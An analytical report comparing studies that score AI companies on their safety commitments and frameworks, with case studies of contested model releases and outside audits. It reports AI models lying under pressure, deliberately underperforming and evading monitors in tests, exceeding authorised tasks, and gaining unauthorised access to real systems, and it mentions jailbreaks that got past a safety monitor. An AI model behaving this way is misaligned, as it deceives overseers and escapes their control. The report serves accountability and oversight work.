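The researchers counted only documents that a company had deliberately released by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, research papers, model cards and policies. They gathered these by hand and used an AI search tool to look for any they had missed. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. For Microsoft, this was its own Phi-4, although Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft lost the point for reporting safety evaluations because the Phi-4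 report did not cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation each time. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. About half the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is only roughly 0.5, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

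A company's overall score is its share of the 30 points. OpenAI came first with 25 (83%), followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with four (13%). The study's abstract gives an average of 52%, but the conference paper by Wang and colleagues gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its text. The scores in the full table add up to 256 of 480 points, or 53.3%.

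### One company's score on one commitment

The commitment to protect model weights became three indicators. This is how Wang and colleagues scored Anthropic on them:

| Indicator | What the researchers found | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Security practices for model weights | Anthropic described measures such as requiring two people to approve access | 1 |
| Programme to detect insider threats | Its safety framework indicated that it had one | 1 |
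| Access only for staff who need it | The framework discussed tools for managing access, but did not specifically say that they restricted access to weights | 0 |

OpenAI also scored 67%, or two points out of three, but it earned the third point and missed the second. The researchers cite an article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees" next to the company's zero for insider threats. OpenAI may well have been setting up the kind of programme the indicator describes, but a news report could not earn the point under the study's rules.

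The study's most striking result is that companies averaged 17% for protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Both figures depend on how Palantir is scored, since the researchers did not believe it developed frontier models. The 17% counts Palantir as a zero, which gives the companies eight of 48 possible points. In the full table, Palantir gets all three points by default because the commitment hardly applies to it. That raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies on zero. It is probably fairest to leave Palantir out, which gives eight of 45 points, or 18%. The result is bad under all three methods. However, Meta's zero is hard to interpret, because Meta released the weights of its main models and the commitment covers only unreleased ones.

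### What a zero means

The Pentagon's inspector general also counted missing evidence against the offices it rated, but its evaluators could ask for documents first. Wang and colleagues worked only from what the companies published. They acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, promised publication, so a company could fulfill the other seven without publishing anything and score zero on them. They argue that it is appropriate to judge the companies on what they disclose because the companies made these commitments publicly and say they support transparency.

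That is a good reason to want disclosure, but a zero still doesn't show that a company broke a promise. The public reporting scores are better evidence of broken promises, because the companies had promised to publish the missing documents. The average score was 64%, so the companies had not shown that they kept about a third of their promises to publish. Some of these zeros are debatable too. Nvidia published results of safety tests for its flagship model but got no point for safety evaluations, because the tests did not cover weapons of mass destruction.

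Security is harder to judge from public documents, because a detailed description of a company's defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk. A company can safely confirm that it has an insider-threat programme, but a brief confirmation is weak evidence that the programme works, and the details that would show this are the ones a company has most reason to keep secret.

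The companies also had different amounts of time between signing and the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The researchers doubt that time explains this difference, since both groups had at least 15 months, and suspect that the commitments fit the first group's businesses better. Inflection's result supports this view. The company signed in July 2023 and scored 37%, the same as Adobe, which signed in September. Apple had only five months, so its low score is much harder to separate from its late start.

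The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, and the other companies averaged 41%. Membership itself earned a company two of the 30 points, which explains only a small part of that gap.

### Points by default and the choice of weights

Palantir got other points by default besides its three for weights. The researchers also gave full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images to companies whose flagship models produce neither. Half of Palantir's 14 points therefore came from commitments that did not apply to it. Anthropic got four points the same way. If only the indicators that applied were counted, Anthropic would have 20 of 26, or 77%, the same as Google.

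Every indicator counts equally, so a commitment counts for more if its text happened to yield more excerpts. Public reporting is worth seven points, while rewards for finding flaws are worth two. Weighting the eight commitments equally instead lowers the overall average to 49% and puts Microsoft (74%) ahead of Google (72%). Neither method is obviously right, because the White House did not say which commitments mattered most.

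### Good disclosure and bad conduct

A company earns credit under the rubric for constructive steps even if it also does something that works against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave such credit to keep the scoring consistent, but came to question whether commitments this vague are meaningful.

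Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, looked more at how well companies had carried out their commitments. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the assessment project AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to find flaws but excluded "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The article also repeats an OpenAI whistleblower's account that the company rushed GPT-4o's safety tests through in a week. That account is compatible with OpenAI's first place in the later study, because the study's rubric doesn't score whether a company spent long enough on its tests.

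The two assessments also contradict each other on whether OpenAI's reward programme covers issues with its models. Stein-Perlman said that it excluded them. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the programme because, they wrote, it had expanded to include model issues, citing an OpenAI announcement from 2023. Both can be right only if OpenAI changed the programme or they meant different things by "model issues". Checking this would only require asking OpenAI.

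Companies have defended their records, though mostly in general terms. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company had not specifically tested whether its models could copy themselves, a test the commitments suggest. The spokesperson said it had tested for autonomous hacking, which could be an early step towards self-copying. Meta also claimed that it met the commitment on information sharing by publishing facts about its models. Wang and colleagues rejected this because, they argued, companies had promised to share more than they told the public. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments next to what it did. The page gives auditors specific claims to test, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its commitments.

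### Grading the safety frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded companies' promises, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of actions. Stelling and Murray's team, from SaferAI, a research group that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the 12 frameworks available in October 2025. They ignored model cards and research papers, partly because large companies publish more of these and partly because an old paper may describe a practice the company has dropped.

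The 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Each criterion is scored from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". One criterion, for example, is whether a company describes the most risk it would accept. Meta scored 75% on this because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it must prevent, while Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to "severe harm" without defining it.

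In a revised version of the study, overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best passage in any framework for each criterion. Companies could therefore improve their frameworks a great deal by adopting what others have already published. No framework stated an acceptable level of risk that combined the severity of a harm with its probability.

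The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, and it includes practices that other dangerous industries took decades to develop. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean it has dealt with about a third of the danger.

The study's findings on audit are especially useful, because an audit could supply the evidence that outside scorers lack. An internal audit is a check by staff who are independent of the people running the safety work, while an external audit brings in another organisation. These are the scores the study discusses for companies with at least some provision for either:

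| Company | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft did best by placing its framework under its ordinary independent audit, though the researchers could not tell whether the auditors would examine AI risks or only paperwork. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, promised yearly external audits of its compliance. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they had worked. OpenAI required outside checks of its security and stress tests of its safeguards, but no audit of whether it followed its framework. All 12 scored zero on whether they promised to let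 outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

SaferAI discloses that it had helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third overall and first for external audit. Because SaferAI was partly grading its own advice, G42's rank is weaker evidence than the other companies' ranks. The grades may still be fair, since a framework written with advice from risk specialists ought to be better than average.

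Here too, the ranking depends on how the parts are weighted. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point overall because it scored 49% on governance and OpenAI scored 35%. OpenAI has the higher average on the other three parts, 33% to 29%. The scores also go out of date quickly. The study graded Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework can score well and still be a poor guide to what the company does. A company might set a threshold so high that a dangerous model never reaches it, or choose an auditor with too little expertise, without losing points. It might also ignore its framework, as they believe xAI did when it released one model without a model card. A careful company with a terse framework, meanwhile, would lose points. They respond that companies ought to document these practices publicly, and that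 a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That response is convincing for a study of frameworks, but showing whether the frameworks matter requires comparing them with what companies do.

### The transparency and safety indexes

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose method inspired the White House study, scores developers each year on 100 indicators. According to Wang and colleagues, these cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model's capabilities and risks, and its distribution and impact on society. The index measures disclosure itself, so it is right to score silence as failure. It is less useful for judging safety, because a developer that admitted to doing no safety tests would still count as transparent on that point.

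The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to assess safety more broadly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a survey of the companies. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and governance. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

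Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top three scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0. The letter grades seem to round down. A B− is normally worth 2.7 and a C+ 2.3, so rounding to the nearest grade would give Anthropic a B− and OpenAI a C+. The finding that no company did better than a C+ therefore depends on the 0.04 points between Anthropic's score and a B−.

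The previous edition, in December 2025, covered eight companies, five of which had answered the survey for the first time, according to Cumming (2025) in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Anthropic led then as well. Since then, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. A company can move up in rank just because a rival gets worse, but the experts did find improvements in Meta's framework, which now gives more detail on how it identifies risks.

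The index shows less progress on what it calls existential safety, meaning plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had received some of the worst possible grades for it in December. In July the Future of Life Institute gave six of the nine companies an F, and the best grade was a D+. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Axios (2026), in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it.

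Unlike the two rubrics, the index can lower a company's score for its conduct even when its published policies are good. Its reviewers thought Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company. They criticised Anthropic's military work, including a reported link to the Minab school strike. They noted that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no published frameworks, largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own choices.

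This flexibility makes the grades harder to check. Wang et al. and Stelling et al. published a reason for every score, so a company can dispute any point it thinks it deserved. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether the seven agreed or a few harsh graders lowered a company's grade. Some reviewers have also taken strong public positions. Sneha Revanur leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". These reviewers know the subject well, but a panel of industry engineers might have graded differently.

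### Whether the rankings agree

Three of these assessments can be compared directly:

| Company | Wang and colleagues, evidence to December 2024 | Stelling and colleagues, frameworks of October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, evidence to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Fourth place |
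| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Not a signatory | 16% | F |

The percentages measure different things, so OpenAI's drop from 83% to 33% does not mean it got worse. The companies' rankings are more comparable. For the eight companies in both of the first two columns, the rank correlation is about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two in all three assessments.

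The assessments disagree most clearly about Google and Meta. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind on frameworks, but Google is well ahead in the other two columns. AI Lab Watch shows an even wider gap, giving Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes more explicit promises about modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other assessments also give credit for research and model cards. If that explanation is right, the scores are compatible, because Meta wrote a slightly firmer policy but Google has more to show for its safety work overall. An investor worried about lawsuits over broken promises might study the framework scores, while a business choosing a model would care more about the tests.

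A disagreement over the same indicator, such as OpenAI's rewards for finding flaws, is more worrying because at least one scorer may have the facts wrong. Agreement can also mislead, because the scorers read many of the same documents and their three rankings are therefore not independent. A company that writes long, detailed policies will tend to do well in all three, whether or not its engineers follow them.

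## Comparing AI companies' safety frameworks with their model releases

The most direct way to find out whether a company follows its safety framework is to check whether it kept a specific promise from the framework when it released a particular model. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, does much of this work and lists policy changes and suspected violations on a dashboard called Watchtower. AI Lab Watch does similar checks.

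The checker starts with the clause in force on the release date and identifies the condition that triggers it, such as a test score or a rating for dangerous capability. The company's own test results usually show whether the model met that condition. If it did, the checker looks in the system card for the action the clause requires. If the action isn't there, the checker asks the company, which may have taken it without reporting it.

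### Finding the version in force

Companies rewrite their frameworks often, so the version on a company's website may not be the one that applied to an older model. xAI is a good example. xAI (2025) published a draft in February 2025 for models it had not yet begun to develop. It followed this with xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) in August, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) in December, which it wrote to comply with SB 53, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) the following June. The last three versions treat lying by a model very differently:

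| Version | Highest rate of lying xAI would accept in a deployed model |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Less than 1 in 2 on a named test |
| 30 December 2025 | Less than 1 in 2 on the same test |
| 30 June 2026 | No figure |

A checker who compared an August 2025 xAI model with xAI's current framework would find no numerical limit. The framework mentions "risk tiers" but doesn't define any, and it has no change log to show that xAI removed the limit. OpenAI included a change log in its April 2025 framework, which makes checking much easier. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development, but a checker should still hold its earlier models to that commitment.

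Companies also change system cards after publishing them. AI Lab Watch noticed that in its card for Grok 4, xAI at first credited the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with testing the model's hacking abilities. A day or two later, xAI removed the institute's name without announcing the change or updating the card's date. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, lists six dated changes from its first month, including a correction to some health test scores.

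Outside archives such as ConductAtlas (2026) can help checkers spot changes to a framework. ConductAtlas logs changes to companies' web pages and stores a fingerprint (a code that changes whenever the text does) for each version. It detected a change to an OpenAI framework's web page on 4 September 2026, the day after the company released GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI had only replaced a link to a related article. The framework itself is a separate file, so a checker would also need a fingerprint of that file.

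### OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), then in force, defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

The framework's safeguards for such a model include protection "against misalignment" if OpenAI uses the model on a large scale inside the company. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and might deceive them or sabotage their research.

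OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking evaluations, including one in which it succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on a network. OpenAI treated the model as having High cybersecurity capability because it could not rule this out.

It is harder to find evidence that OpenAI took the action its framework requires. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but not in real time, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use, which is supposed to show that the company has dealt with a risk. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore violating SB 53.

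OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction (long-range autonomy). In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that substitute tests and expert judgment had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

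The table in OpenAI's framework has separate columns for capabilities, risks and safeguards. The condition "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy is in the risk column, where OpenAI describes a model that gets around the company's own controls. The safeguards column does not include this condition. OpenAI can reasonably argue that a safeguard is unnecessary if the risk it addresses cannot arise, and the heading of the safeguards column calls them "guidelines". A separate entry on autonomy is also unclear, because it calls for a misalignment report if a model is High in any category, which could mean every such model or only the autonomous ones.

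The critics still have the better reading, because the framework already covers models that lack autonomy. "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of the arguments OpenAI can make in a Safeguards Report to show that a misaligned model would be safe. OpenAI could have made that argument in a report, with evidence for its internal safety group to review, but instead used it to explain why it didn't need the safeguards.

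The evidence about autonomy was also mixed. *Model Evaluation*, by the security firm Irregular, found weaknesses in the model's long-horizon planning, and the model completed none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios. But US government testers saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours of work. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy. It had rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

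The dispute concerns only one safeguard. OpenAI did write a report on its protections against misuse by outsiders, and it published a summary. Testers it had recruited found six "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably got past an automated monitor meant to block dangerous requests. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over them. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient. An auditor can therefore confirm that OpenAI wrote the report, but not that the safeguards were sufficient.

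In July, experts again raised the misalignment clause, telling Fortune (2026) that they doubted OpenAI had properly implemented it. By September, the company was applying it to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the model's hacking ability and autonomy meant the framework required safeguards even for internal use. The company had paused any internal work with the model that did not yet comply. This is a good sign for Astra, but it doesn't settle the earlier dispute, because an autonomous model would need the safeguards under either reading of the clause.

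### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the Midas Project's complaint about the update. She quotes Google's Frontier Safety Framework as requiring evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The new Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

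That comparison exaggerates the effect of the update, because longer reasoning can raise a model's score even if the model is unchanged. The previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. But the clause, as Gallagher quotes it, is about performance, whether or not the underlying model is new.

When the Midas Project asked for the new evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. The reply did not address whether performance had materially increased. When asked again, Google said it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the new Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start. If so, users had a new model for seven days while Google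 pointed to tests of the old one.

Her suspicion is plausible given the timing, but Google has not confirmed it. If the additional evaluations took place before launch, Google kept the promise Gallagher quotes, which required it to evaluate the model but did not require it to publish the results. If it relied only on the old tests, it probably broke the promise. Google could settle this by publishing when it ran the additional evaluations and exactly which model its staff tested.

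### xAI's limit on lying

The clearest case is also the simplest to check, because it depends on two numbers. In its August 2025 framework, xAI wrote that its criterion for deployment was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test that asks a model about a fact, first neutrally and then under pressure to lie. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model said when asked neutrally.

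Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model, without mentioning the limit. xAI released the model anyway, saying that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant and that the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". It also considered the model less capable than Grok 4 of helping with weapons or hacking.

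AI Lab Watch pointed out the violation in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and The Information reported it that autumn. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch accused xAI of trying to break its policy quietly. The accusation is only partly fair, because xAI had published the incriminating figure itself. When AI Lab Watch republished the piece a week after first publishing it, it noted that xAI had not replied.

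xAI had a possible defence that AI Lab Watch did not discuss. AI Lab Watch treated the limit as unconditional, but near the end of the framework xAI wrote that, for some types of release, the benefits might conceivably outweigh the risks that a benchmark identified. It could have argued that a coding model was such a release. But its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that it might give to trusted defenders, whereas it made Grok Code Fast 1 available to business customers and through other companies' products. The model card also contains no comparison of benefits and risks. Without one, this was a breach.

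It is less clear that the breach was dangerous. AI Lab Watch itself considers MASK a poor measure of the risk of losing control of an AI system, because a model that lies when told to play a salesman may have no hidden aims of its own. The limit was also lenient because it counted only lies, so a model could meet it by evading questions while rarely telling the truth. An earlier xAI model, Grok 2, lied in 63% of cases, was honest in only 14%, and mostly evaded the question in the rest. Gallagher argues that losing control is a greater risk with coding agents than with chatbots, which makes xAI's excuse look worse. She is probably right about the risk, since agents can run commands and change files, but MASK does not test whether an agent reports its own actions honestly.

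xAI's next result was barely within the limit. Gallagher gives a figure of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. She calls this an "honesty rate" but presumably means dishonesty, because she describes it as just below the threshold. That model complied, though a result so close to the limit is weak evidence of safety, especially if xAI was training its models with the test in mind.

xAI kept the limit in its December 2025 framework, so for the first half of 2026 it was part of the document that SB 53 required the company to follow. After xAI removed it in June, the same score would no longer be a clear breach.

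### Late and missing system cards

An auditor cannot compare a release with a framework if the company has published neither a framework nor test results. xAI promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework by February 2025 but produced only a draft. In the draft, xAI promised an updated version within three months, but it took six. The Midas Project (2025) assessed all sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments and reported in February 2025 that they had fallen short.

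Fortune (2025) reported in July that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report. xAI published the model card and its safety framework on 20 August, so people had been using the model for more than a month before they could see what xAI had tested.

The card also shows why a checker should test the model directly where possible. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful queries. AI Lab Watch found that, about a week after the card came out, the model responded to a direct request for instructions on making sarin, a nerve agent. xAI's test questions may have been unrealistic, or the company may not yet have switched on the safeguards it described. By early September the model was refusing the request.

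A missing model card breaks a promise only if the company promised to publish the information. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said only that it "may publish" test results, so it could leave them out without breaking that clause. OpenAI said in its Preparedness Framework that it "will release" its findings for major deployments, including information on safeguards for any model above the High threshold. OpenAI's promise is much better for the public, but it also gives watchdogs more chances to catch the company breaking it.

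### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It is written for regulators, and OpenAI uses it to comply with SB 53. It describes four categories of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI uses tiers from one to three to estimate how serious some of these risks are.

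In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini also found no sections in the system cards corresponding to the four categories. The Astra card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists no tiers added after the complaint.

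OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work, and that the newer document described how that work fits regulatory requirements. This explains why OpenAI reported results under the older framework, but not why it left out the tiers.

OpenAI promised less than the accusation suggests. Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to assign every model a tier in all four categories. But OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it has not defined any for harmful manipulation. It describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". In the passages on assessing risk, OpenAI describes what it estimates and documents but does not promise to publish a tier for each model. The accusation therefore depends on whether the framework's rules on model reporting or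 SB 53 itself required OpenAI to publish the results.

The missing tier matters little for hacking, because readers can work it out themselves. OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the Preparedness Framework, which defines Critical in almost the same words as tier 3.

They cannot do the same for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. A model is in tier 2 if, among other things, it can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI reported in the system card that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found these abilities mostly in tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring, and it judged Astra better aligned than its predecessor. Still, a reader can't tell whether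 the company considers "sometimes" close enough to "reliably" for tier 2. Publishing the tier would make this clear, so the Midas Project was right to ask for it even if OpenAI had no duty to provide it.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

Two weeks after that complaint, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

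In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The risk appears to have exceeded that level, and OpenAI did what the clause requires. Nobody seems to have accused it of wrongdoing in this case.

OpenAI's decision to delay a flagship model is good evidence that a safety test can stop a release there, which the White House commitments never guaranteed. Such a delay is expensive, so it is stronger evidence than another promise would be. It may also have made commercial sense, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

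Outsiders know much less about this decision than about the disputed releases, because system cards come with releases and OpenAI did not release this model. The public has Jain's explanation and press reports, but no test scores or pass mark. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Comparing the two models' results on the same tests would show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or changed the standard.

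### Sorting the outcomes

| Case | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed wording | OpenAI says the safeguard also depended on autonomy |
| Deep Think update | Late compliance, if Google's account is right | Google says it ran more tests, but a new model card came a week later |
| xAI's first full framework | Late compliance | xAI published it six months after the Seoul deadline |
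| Grok Code Fast 1 | Breach | The model lied in 71.9% of cases, and the limit was below 50% |
| Risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Disputed wording | OpenAI may not have promised to publish them |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Compliance | OpenAI held the model back after it failed alignment tests |

Of the two disputes over wording, OpenAI's case on GPT-5.3-Codex is weaker than the case on the risk tiers, because OpenAI had to add a condition that is missing from the safeguards column, while the qualification "where appropriate and practicable" was already in the text on the tiers. The Deep Think case is the least certain, because it depends on tests that Google has described in one sentence. No independent body settles such questions before a release, as Gallagher points out, so in practice each company interprets its own rules.

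### Why these cases cannot give a rate of compliance

Watchdogs look for suspected failures and publish the ones they find. They rarely write about a company that ran a required test, passed it and released its model on time. The one clear breach in six cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often companies break their promises.

Watchdogs don't report how many commitments they checked, so their published cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Four problems would mean a 2% failure rate if they had checked 200 commitments and 50% if they had checked eight, but the published cases would look the same. Gallagher concludes from her cases that safety commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. Her cases show that this can happen, but not how often, and OpenAI's later decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of a commitment that did not give way.

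Watchdogs are also more likely to catch violations by companies that make precise promises and publish their results. AI Lab Watch could prove xAI's breach because xAI had set a numerical limit and then reported a score above it. A company that set no limit or kept its score secret would have looked better. OpenAI appears in this section more often than any other company partly because it publishes long system cards, which give critics a lot to examine.

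Public reports of successes are also selective. A company has good reason to publicise a model it held back for safety, and less reason to mention one it released after a narrow vote or a last-minute exception. Outsiders also miss some successes, because if engineers fix a problem early, knowing the model would otherwise fail its tests, the release looks ordinary.

A fair estimate would require choosing the cases before looking at the results. The Midas Project's report on the Seoul commitments came closer to this, because it covered every company that had signed. A group could also take every major model released in a year, list each clause the model had triggered, and publish the passes and failures. It would need a third category, probably a large one, for promises that outsiders cannot check. For example, OpenAI promises that its internal safety group will review the evidence on a model's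 safeguards, but only people inside the company can see how carefully the group does so.

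## Outside reviewers with access to confidential information

Outsiders can judge how carefully a company's safety group works only if the company opens its files to them. A few companies have started to do this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has published several reviews that draw on confidential material, most of them about Anthropic.

### What inside access adds

A reviewer with access can read drafts, ask why a figure changed and interview the people who ran a test. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR also sent written questions and interviewed staff. For its review of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public report and received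 answers to more than two dozen questions.

Access also lets a reviewer compare what a company tells the public with what it writes privately. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Although the public statement was not false, readers could easily conclude from it that Anthropic was well short of doubling its speed.

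Reviewers can also gather their own evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A later progress report by METR (2026) sorts incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its instructions and how deceptive it was. METR says its deeper access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed before.

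Sometimes a company finds a problem while preparing for an outside review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did, and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the outside reviewer, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. Without METR's request, Anthropic might not have checked the set containing the fourth incident.

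### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed making this kind of access routine. Under their proposal for "frontier AI auditing", outside experts would use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would apply to developers whose models are at most a year behind the best.

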